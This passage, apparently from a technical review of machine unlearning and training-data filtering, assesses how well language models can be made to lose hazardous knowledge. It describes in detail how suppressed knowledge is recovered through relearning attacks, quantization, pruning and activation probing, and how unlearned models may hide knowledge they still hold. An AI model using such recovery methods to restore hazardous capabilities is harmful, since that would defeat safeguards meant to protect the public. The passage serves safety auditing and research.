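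RMU, which came out with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations instead of output probabilities. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \underset{D_f}{\text{average}}\;\|z_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\;\underset{D_r}{\text{average}}\;\|z_\theta(t) - z_0(t)\|^2$$

Here $z_\theta(t)$ and $z_0(t)$ are the activations that the current and original models produce for token $t$ at a chosen layer. The averages run over the tokens of each text, then over all the texts in the forget set $D_f$ or the retain set $D_r$. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ scales it. The first term pushes the activations for every token of hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for other text as they were.

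RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the model's activations for all the tokens that follow. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* separates the effect into a flood of junk in the activations and something deeper that keeps the knowledge out of reach even after the junk is removed.

### When an answer counts as gone

Deeb and Roger count knowledge as removed only if the unlearned weights have zero mutual information with the answer, which is a much stricter standard than either loss. In their example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the training text said the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

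Gradient ascent fits this definition poorly because it uses the answer. It lowers the probability of "1948" because the text contains it, and would have lowered that of "1949" if the text had contained that instead. If it lowers the probability too far, 1948 becomes oddly improbable compared with the years on either side, which reveals the answer. RMU avoids this particular problem because its target is the same whatever the text contains. But neither loss includes a term for the knowledge still in the weights.

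Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, but test scores give a lower bound. If a question has four equally likely options, and someone using the weights picks the right one a fraction $a$ of the time, then the weights hold an average of at least

$$2 - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. This comes to 0 bits at 25% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%. A low score gives a low bound, but the true amount may be much higher, so an auditor needs a test that draws out as much as possible.

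### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 to distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. They chose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, and split them into two parts. They applied unlearning to both parts, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. Because retraining can undo a general suppression of answers but can't teach the model the facts in the second part, any of those facts that come back must have stayed in the weights.

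They measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

They tested Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and their trimmed version of WMDP, all of which the model had learned in its main training. They tried gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material it was meant to preserve had fallen to 25%, the event dates could still be recovered.

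In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 68.4% of the questions about event dates correctly before unlearning, 33.0% after RMU, and 64.3% after retraining. By the formula above, those scores imply at least 0.60, 0.02 and 0.49 bits per question. An auditor who stopped testing after RMU would have concluded that almost none of the knowledge was left.

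The test depends on the facts being independent. If some of them helped the model work out others, a higher score could mean that it had only just learned the answers. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on some of them. It scored at most 31% on the rest, not far above guessing. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others whether or not the model could program before.

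Where facts do overlap, an auditor needs a different comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a toolkit for models that handle images as well as text, gives the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set the same amount of retraining. If the unlearned model consistently recovers faster, it probably still holds some of the knowledge. A high final score isn't enough to show this, because any model could learn the material with enough training.

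### Why facts from fine-tuning flatter a method

Many unlearning experiments use invented facts, which researchers add by fine-tuning, a short extra stage of training. This lets them control what the model knows, but it can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger added the random birthdays this way and found recovery rates below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate.

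The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They had only one data set of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, dangerous knowledge usually enters a model during its main training, so an auditor should discount a method that has worked only on invented people.

### An audit that reads activations

In their January 2026 audit, Goel and colleagues looked for leftover information without retraining the model. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on text about invented authors, using a technique called partial information decomposition. Let $Y$ be whether a text belongs to the forget set, $B$ the original model's activations, and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information in the original activations splits into two parts:

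$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{unique}} + I_{\cap}$$

The first part, which they call unlearned knowledge, is present only in the original model. The second, which they call residual knowledge, is present in both. To estimate residual knowledge, they trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and required the two classifiers to agree.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, gradient difference 0.32, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set had 0.002. These estimates are lower bounds, so a high one is evidence that knowledge remains. They also correlated, at 0.45 to 0.71, with the success of two attempts to reverse the unlearning.

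A low figure is much less reassuring. RMU came out best in this audit, yet relearning tests recover most of what it seems to erase. RMU probably scored well because it scrambles the activations that the audit reads. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers fail on RMU models even though people have extracted the knowledge in other ways. The audit also measures whether a text was in the forget set, and a model could retain that information without retaining the facts in the text, or vice versa.

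Other researchers judge unlearning by comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used a population of retrained models. The unlearned models' internal representations often differed from those of the retrained models by more than the retrained models differed from one another, even when the outputs suggested that unlearning had succeeded. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied the paths between models' weights and concluded that most approximate methods differ from retraining in their internal mechanisms. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore much of the unlearned information after most of them.

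### Rounding and pruning

Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, and this can accidentally undo unlearning. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that existing unlearning methods changed a typical weight by 1/828 to 1/47 of the smallest gap between those values. The old and new weights therefore usually round to the same value.

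If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of 1/47 of the gap moves it across a boundary about 2% of the time, and a change of 1/828 about 0.1% of the time. At least 98% of the weights in the compressed model would then be the same as without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) states formally that when the rounded versions of the original and unlearned models differ in so few weights, they behave alike, and the knowledge returns. The few weights that do cross a boundary move by a whole step, which may be why recovery is often only partial.

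The amount of recovery varies a lot. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found up to 83% recovery, but in their own tests on WMDP's biology questions, gradient-based methods lost only about 5 to 7 percentage points of their effect. The methods that lost less of their effect had mostly done little to begin with, lowering accuracy on hazardous questions by an average of 1.6 points. *TRACE* (2026) reports that pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save space, can also weaken unlearning in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

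Researchers have built unlearning methods whose effects survive rounding. Sadhu and colleagues' own method changes about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change too small to cross a rounding boundary. After 4-bit rounding, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by a further 4 points instead of recovering. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a large gain from perturbing about 0.1% of the weights. *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also describe forgetting that lasts at 4 bits.

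These methods fix a problem for anyone who publishes compressed models. But surviving rounding shows only that the changes were large enough to last, and large changes can also hide knowledge without removing it.

### Methods built to withstand relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning works so well. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the rest. Existing methods mostly shift the dominant directions, which many facts share, so retraining on some facts shifts them back for all. In a simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the change that retraining undoes along direction $k$ is about

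$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the amount of retraining, and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to recover.

Their method leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. The table compares plain RMU with their strongest general recipe, which combines this idea with two earlier techniques. Each cell gives accuracy after unlearning, then after retraining.

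| Questions | Original model | Plain RMU | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event dates | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |
| WMDP biology (trimmed) | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (trimmed) | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |

The new combination also lowered MMLU scores by less than 1.5 points, while RMU lowered them by 8 to 20. These results concern knowledge from the model's main training, where the 2024 methods failed.

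They don't establish that the knowledge is gone, though. By the researchers' own formula, the neglected directions resist retraining because they recover slowly, and information still in the model could also recover slowly. The researchers also argue that retraining can't reliably rebuild those directions, however long it runs. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. They also examined a method designed to resist retraining, and a more thorough search recovered as much knowledge as they got from the original model.

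Other hardened methods have been less successful. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several methods from the same starting accuracy on WMDP and finds that accuracy generally recovers more slowly after its own method, but describes this as "delayed rather than prevented recovery". In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the most demanding relearning test raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 63% after plain NPO and to 36% after a hardened version.

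*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. When the researchers tried to teach both models the forgotten material again (Korean in one experiment, multiplication and division in another), the new network learned it substantially more slowly. We would expect this if the unlearned model still held knowledge that its outputs didn't reveal, since the new network had been trained only on those outputs.

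### Unlearned models as agents

Many models now run as agents that search databases, use software tools and write out intermediate steps. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in this setting, using personal details such as dates of birth. They checked six places where a secret could appear, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

When the secret was in the weights, none of 20 published weight-based methods demonstrably removed it. Some left it easy to extract, some broke the agent, and some failed to match a retrained model. One method that taught the model to refuse resisted the extraction tests, but Yu and colleagues couldn't verify that the knowledge was gone. The only intervention that achieved selective forgetting worked by corrupting the input.

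Unlearning can't help when the secret is in the prompt or in a database that the agent searches. In those cases, standard tests of the weights showed no leak, but the agent revealed the secret on 22% to 86% of queries. An auditor who has cleared a model's weights still has to check what the operator has connected the model to.

### How a model can fall silent and keep the knowledge

Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the knowledge was still there after unlearning. They taught it random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the unlearning couldn't change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. The later layers had learned to block the answers for particular people. The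 relearning test brought accuracy on the blocked birthdays back to 83%.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, traced the same effect to a single number. Their tiny network compressed 16 features into 4 dimensions and then output which were present. In the case they studied most closely, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along one axis. They trained the network to stop outputting B while keeping its representation of the input fixed.

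The network learned to keep the output for B below the threshold at which a ReLU lets a signal through. The output's score for distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring one bias, a constant added just before the ReLU, raised the score to 0.815, which shows that the signal for B was still present before the ReLU.

### Dense storage or the training objective

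Samanta and colleagues' network also shows how overlap could favor hiding knowledge over removing it. Deleting B's direction from the representation more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046, while silencing B's output did not harm A. A method that has to protect A will therefore tend to silence B's output rather than delete its direction. If dense storage increases overlap, it could make hiding more likely.

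But the training objective seems able to leave knowledge hidden in a model even when density plays no part. When Deeb and Roger dropped the retain loss, so that nothing rewarded the model for keeping other knowledge, retraining still often brought the facts back. The need to protect overlapping knowledge can't explain those cases. Gradient ascent rewards only a lower probability on certain text, and a small change that blocks the answer achieves this as well as one that destroys the storage.

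Facts whose storage overlaps can also be removed cleanly. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that stores facts by adding them together in a single list of 2,048 numbers. Subtracting one fact's contribution cut its recall from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, and left the other four facts intact. However, this memory holds facts from the text the model is reading, not from training. It can also recompute exactly what each fact added, which nobody can do for the weights of an ordinary language model.

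Overlap may even help to remove knowledge in some conditions. When Samanta and colleagues let their network change its representation and trained it only on the other 15 features, with B still in the inputs, B's contribution shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 because B had been interfering with those features. When they left B out of the inputs, its contribution didn't shrink. A retain set that leaves out the hazardous topic resembles the second case, which may be one reason hidden knowledge persists. However, they didn't test language models, and a more powerful classifier could still detect some trace of B after its contribution had shrunk. Features that didn't share a direction also faded, so the overlap between A and B may not have been the cause.

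Comparisons between models of different sizes are inconclusive. Shah and colleagues found that larger models gave back fewer of the forgotten facts about Harry Potter, but with one of their two methods, larger models gave back more of the facts about politicians. They tested only four models and didn't measure how densely any of them stored facts.

If the training objective is the main problem, a better one should help. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) trains a model so that its activations on the forget set are statistically independent of the next token. RMU also achieves this, but crudely, by making all those activations the same. The newer method lets them differ as long as they don't help predict that token. This objective is closer to Deeb and Roger's definition than lowering a probability is, but it constrains only the activations, not the weights, so a model could satisfy it and still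 fail a relearning test.

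## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

It is hard to search for or erase knowledge in a trained model, largely because nobody knows where it is stored. A developer can avoid this problem by acting earlier. One option is to leave dangerous text out of the training data, so that the model never stores its contents. The other is to train the model on the text but confine what it learns from it to a chosen set of weights, then delete those weights.

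Leaving a fact out of the training data can make it fully absent from the weights, which unlearning can't do. If nothing in the training data depends on whether an answer is 1948 or 1949, the weights can't depend on it either. The model then meets Deeb and Roger's definition of absence exactly, however densely it stores everything else. But the developer has to be sure that no mention of the fact got into the data.

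### Training without the dangerous documents

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. One model trained on all of the text, while the models trained on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens.

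The full filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two keywords from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. In the second, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers' strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, 8.42% in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Even with a classifier, a filter removes a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this filter catches 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it picks out are targets.

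The unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore added a harder test of 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

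The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods withstood. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes what such results show. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

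Filtering didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at answering from the abstract, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. A company that runs its own model could use this to its advantage by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library that only vetted users can access, leaving everyone else without the facts.

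The researchers also tried mixing in false versions of the hazardous documents, hoping to teach the models wrong answers. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Filtering single tokens

If a harmless document contains a dangerous passage, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the passage or discard the harmless text with it. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from quotations scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses this example to argue for filtering individual tokens instead.

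They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve. To label the tokens, they took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, marked the tokens that activated them in a sample of text, and trained a small classifier on those labels. In one version, the model still gets the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces these tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

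Rathi and Radford measure the success of filtering by how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, that was about one-thirtieth of the original computation after document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth after token removal. Computation in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so the model was about as good on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters after document filtering, and one with about 20 million after token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and token filtering had more effect than document filtering at every size.

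The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, they did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognizing them. After the same refusal training, models trained this way refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Models trained on filtered documents did much worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

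### Storing the knowledge where it can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of steering chosen knowledge into chosen weights. Shilov and colleagues refined it into selective gradient masking, or SGTM, the technique Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the dangerous topic. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then depends on how a classifier has labeled each piece of text:

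1. **Dangerous text.** The whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved weights.
2. **Harmless text.** The reserved weights count as zero, so the network learns to manage without them, and training changes only the other weights.
3. **Text with no confident label.** The model trains in the ordinary way, and any weight may change.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

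The method copes with missed text because, once the reserved weights have specialized in a topic, the network uses them whenever that topic comes up. Training on unlabeled text about the topic therefore mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By that measure, less than 1% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns from all the text the filter misses. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

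They then used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. SGTM removed more biology than a filter that discarded every biology article, and more than a stricter filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also kept more knowledge of those neighboring subjects than the stricter filter did. SGTM needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Regaining the lost biology took 350 steps of retraining after either SGTM or the stricter filter, and 50 after RMU.

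These models are small, and Shilov and colleagues judged them only by how well they predict text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a similar method to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. One model with 800 million parameters roughly matched five models trained on differently filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute.

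When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, their method did better than filtering. With the modules deleted, their model predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. A model trained on data filtered with the same labels did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, hasn't applied the method to its production models.

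Developers can use bits per parameter to plan the size of the reserved part, which has to be large enough for what it is meant to hold. *Gradient Routing* lists this among the things a developer should consider. At 2 bits per parameter, each 49-million-weight module in the 800-million-parameter model has room for about 98 million bits. But a part that is large enough by this estimate can still be too small in practice, as Boglioni and colleagues found when they confined facts to 1% of a model's weights. If the reserved part is too small, the model may store some of what it learns from unlabeled text in other weights, where it will remain after the reserved part is deleted.

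### Adding suppression to filtering

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) makes use of the dangerous documents that a filter removes. Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

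The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model had to be retrained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
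| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what that model trained on. Suppression did little harm to general ability and somewhat more to biology. Every model in the study caught up with its unfiltered counterpart, and on medical exam questions suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of retraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used different settings for the largest, so the trend with size is tentative.

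Filtering alone resisted only 100,000 tokens of retraining here and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned from educational web pages, so it had probably seen little text in the style of a medical paper. A filtered model could close much of the gap with it by learning that style and vocabulary, without learning many medical facts. *Deep Ignorance* asked about specific facts, which retraining on other papers can't supply. An auditor who reads that a model resists a certain amount of retraining should therefore check what the model had to recover.

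Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether suppression reduces the medical knowledge left after filtering or only arranges the network so that relearning is slower.

### Text that gets past the filter

No filter catches everything. Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal helps by catching more of the unwanted text, but it also reduces the model's general ability somewhat.

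Filtering is also uneven in practice. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

The research on storage gives some reason to think that a filter may only need to make a fact rarer than the threshold that Gu and colleagues found. A filter that removes 99% of the mentions of a fact makes it 100 times rarer. By the exponent they measured, a model would then have to be about 55 times larger to learn the fact as readily as before. The remaining mentions might therefore do little harm in a 7-billion-parameter model's training data until someone trains a model with nearly 400 billion parameters on the same data.

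This calculation assumes that the filter misses each fact equally often, which is unlikely. A filter built on English keywords might remove 99% of dangerous text and still miss every copy of a document in another language. The experiments with missing labels have the same weakness, because the researchers mostly chose at random which labels to hide or flip. Roland and colleagues leave the study of less random errors to future work.

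### Whether larger models undo the benefit

Larger models are better at learning from a few examples, so they might learn more from whatever a filter misses. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on the same data and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed markedly on rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also treats recall as depending on both model size and how often a topic appears.

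Roland and colleagues report that their larger filtered models were better at the removed topics than their smaller ones in absolute terms, which is the measure that matters for misuse. The effect of filtering still grew with size, both in their models and in Rathi and Radford's, but both groups measured that effect by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any topic mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtered text teaches just as well. Larger models get more of their improvement from learning about the topic itself, so filtering leaves them further behind the unfiltered models.

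Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse in much larger models, if these can learn a dangerous ability from a few examples the filter missed. Small experiments may not reveal this. A 410-million-parameter model trained by Gu and colleagues recalled almost none of its biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Recall rises just as abruptly when a model is enlarged past a threshold size. If a developer tests a filter on a small model and finds no dangerous knowledge, the reason may therefore be the model's size rather than the filter.

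### Skills rebuilt from harmless text

Even a perfect filter removes only text about the dangerous topic, and other text may teach the same abilities. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether models can develop unsafe capabilities from data that passed a filter. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, so it could miss text on other subjects that makes a model better at medicine.

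*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that were trained without any pictures the filter had labeled unsafe, yet still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The strictest available filter lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The models may have combined harmless elements into something unsafe, though even the strictest filter could have missed some unsafe pictures. Language models may not behave the same way.

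The strength of this objection depends on whether the missing knowledge is factual or procedural. A model can't work out a founding year that was missing from its training data, but it may be able to work out a method from things it would learn anyway, such as general chemistry or how to troubleshoot a failed experiment. Spare capacity matters little here, because even a small model has room for a compact rule. Filtering is therefore much better evidence that a model lacks particular facts than that it lacks an ability.

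## What it would take to certify that knowledge is absent

A developer who filters out or unlearns a dangerous topic will sooner or later want to state that the model doesn't know it. That statement can mean at least four different things:

1. **Unused data:** nobody trained the model on the dangerous material.
2. **No information:** the weights contain no information about the answers, as Deeb and Roger's definition requires.
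3. **No performance:** the model can't answer the questions or carry out the task, however anyone prompts it.
4. **No cheap recovery:** nobody can give the model the ability with a small amount of further training.

The fourth claim matters most for open-weight models, and none of the other three guarantees it.

### Why the other claims don't prevent recovery

Poor test performance gives the least assurance that knowledge is absent. Xiao, Xu and colleagues tested a Llama model after unlearning with RMU. It did little better than guessing on event dates, but retraining it on other dates restored nearly all of its original score.

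Leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later, either. Rosati and colleagues taught a small language model a classification task and then scrubbed the task from it. The scrubbed model took an average of 252 training steps to relearn the task, while a version that had never trained on it took about 75. General language training had evidently prepared the never-taught version, because a model with random weights still hadn't learned the task after 1,000 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the never-taught version did worse than the scrubbed one on the material both were supposed to handle.

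Rosati and colleagues address the claim of no information with a model that has a single weight, $a$. The input $x$ is either +1 or −1, the task is to repeat it, and the model outputs $ax$. When $a = 0$, the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the right answer. One training step of the right size moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always correct. If nobody had trained $a$ before that step, the first three claims were all true of the model, yet recovery took only one step.

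The example depends on the task being a simple rule. A few training examples of a skill may be enough for the model to handle the remaining cases, but restoring a random birthday requires supplying the birthday itself. A model that has no information may therefore still be quick to retrain, and this is a bigger problem for procedures than for facts.

### What 300 questions can show

Performance is the easiest of the four claims to test. Suppose an auditor has a list of the facts that make up a dangerous topic, draws 300 at random and asks the model about each, and the model recalls none. If it could recall a share $p$ of the whole list, the chance of 300 misses in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

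$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If the model answers none of $n$ questions correctly, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it recalls no more than about $3/n$ of the list, which is about 1% for 300 questions.

If the list comes to a million bits, 1% of it is 10,000 bits, enough to store the personal details of about 210 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Showing that the model recalls nothing takes far more questions. Suppose the list has 20,000 facts and the model knows exactly one. The chance that a random sample includes that fact equals the share of the list sampled, so the auditor needs 19,000 questions for 95% confidence. The calculation also counts every fact equally, although the fact the audit misses could be the one an attacker needs.

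The calculation covers only facts on the list, so if the list is compiled from English papers, the result doesn't apply to a manual in another language. The tested facts must also be drawn from the list at random. WMDP's experts sensibly wrote questions about what they thought an attacker would need, but those questions aren't a random sample.

The limit also assumes that the model states every fact it has encoded. If it recalls only a share $r$ of them, the limit on encoded facts rises to about $3/(nr)$. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63% of what it had encoded from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, which would raise the limit from 1% to 1.6%. The smallest Gemma model recalled about 6%, and a model with that rate could fail all 300 questions while holding 17% of the list in its weights. The auditor doesn't know $r$ for a dangerous topic, and a model that refuses questions will have a lower $r$.

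Multiple-choice questions loosen the limit further. A model that knows nothing gets about 75 of 300 four-option questions right by guessing, but a score of 75 is also compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a model that knows nearly 6% of the answers.

The precision of a random sample depends on how many facts are tested, not on the size of the model, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. If a model recalled none of 4,000 facts drawn at random from the list, the limit on how much of the list it could still know would be 0.075%, or 750 bits out of the million, whether the model had 7 billion parameters or 7 trillion. Without a list, the model's capacity makes it impossible to check everything it knows. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters may hold 14 billion bits, about 1.75 million times the maximum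 of 8,000 bits that a test of 4,000 four-option questions, slightly larger than WMDP, can sample.

### Formal guarantees for unlearning

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. It covers the method, not any particular model the method produces. Let $U$ be the model that results from training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set, and let $R$ be a reference model trained without the forget set. Both are random, because chance plays a part in training and unlearning. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every forget set and every set $S$ of possible models,

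$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both small, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the data.

Suppose $\delta = 0$, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a model unlearned the data or never saw it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, examining the weights can make the observer at most 52.5% sure of either answer. With $\varepsilon = 5$, that limit rises to 99.3%, so a guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$ rules out very little.

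Even a perfect unlearning guarantee covers only the removed data. If a document in the retain set states the same fact, the reference model will probably contain that fact, and the guarantee allows the unlearned model to contain it too.

Most of the proofs also don't apply to language models. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that most certified methods require a convex loss or a single best setting of the weights. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training moves toward the bottom wherever it starts, and removing a few examples shifts the bottom by an amount that mathematicians can bound. A language model's loss has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. Only a handful of methods have proofs for losses like this. One of them, rewind-to-delete, has a formal analysis only for training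 that uses the whole data set at every step, but developers train language models on small batches.

### Testing the guarantees

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit that can show a claimed $\varepsilon$ to be too low. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data that might need forgetting into batches, and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen batches, then unlearn those batches.
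3. Examine only the unlearned model, and guess which batches it had trained on. (The auditor practices on separate runs first.)
4. Repeat with new random choices, and count the correct guesses.

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the guesses can't be much better than chance. A high count of correct guesses therefore gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, which the researchers calculated at 95% confidence.

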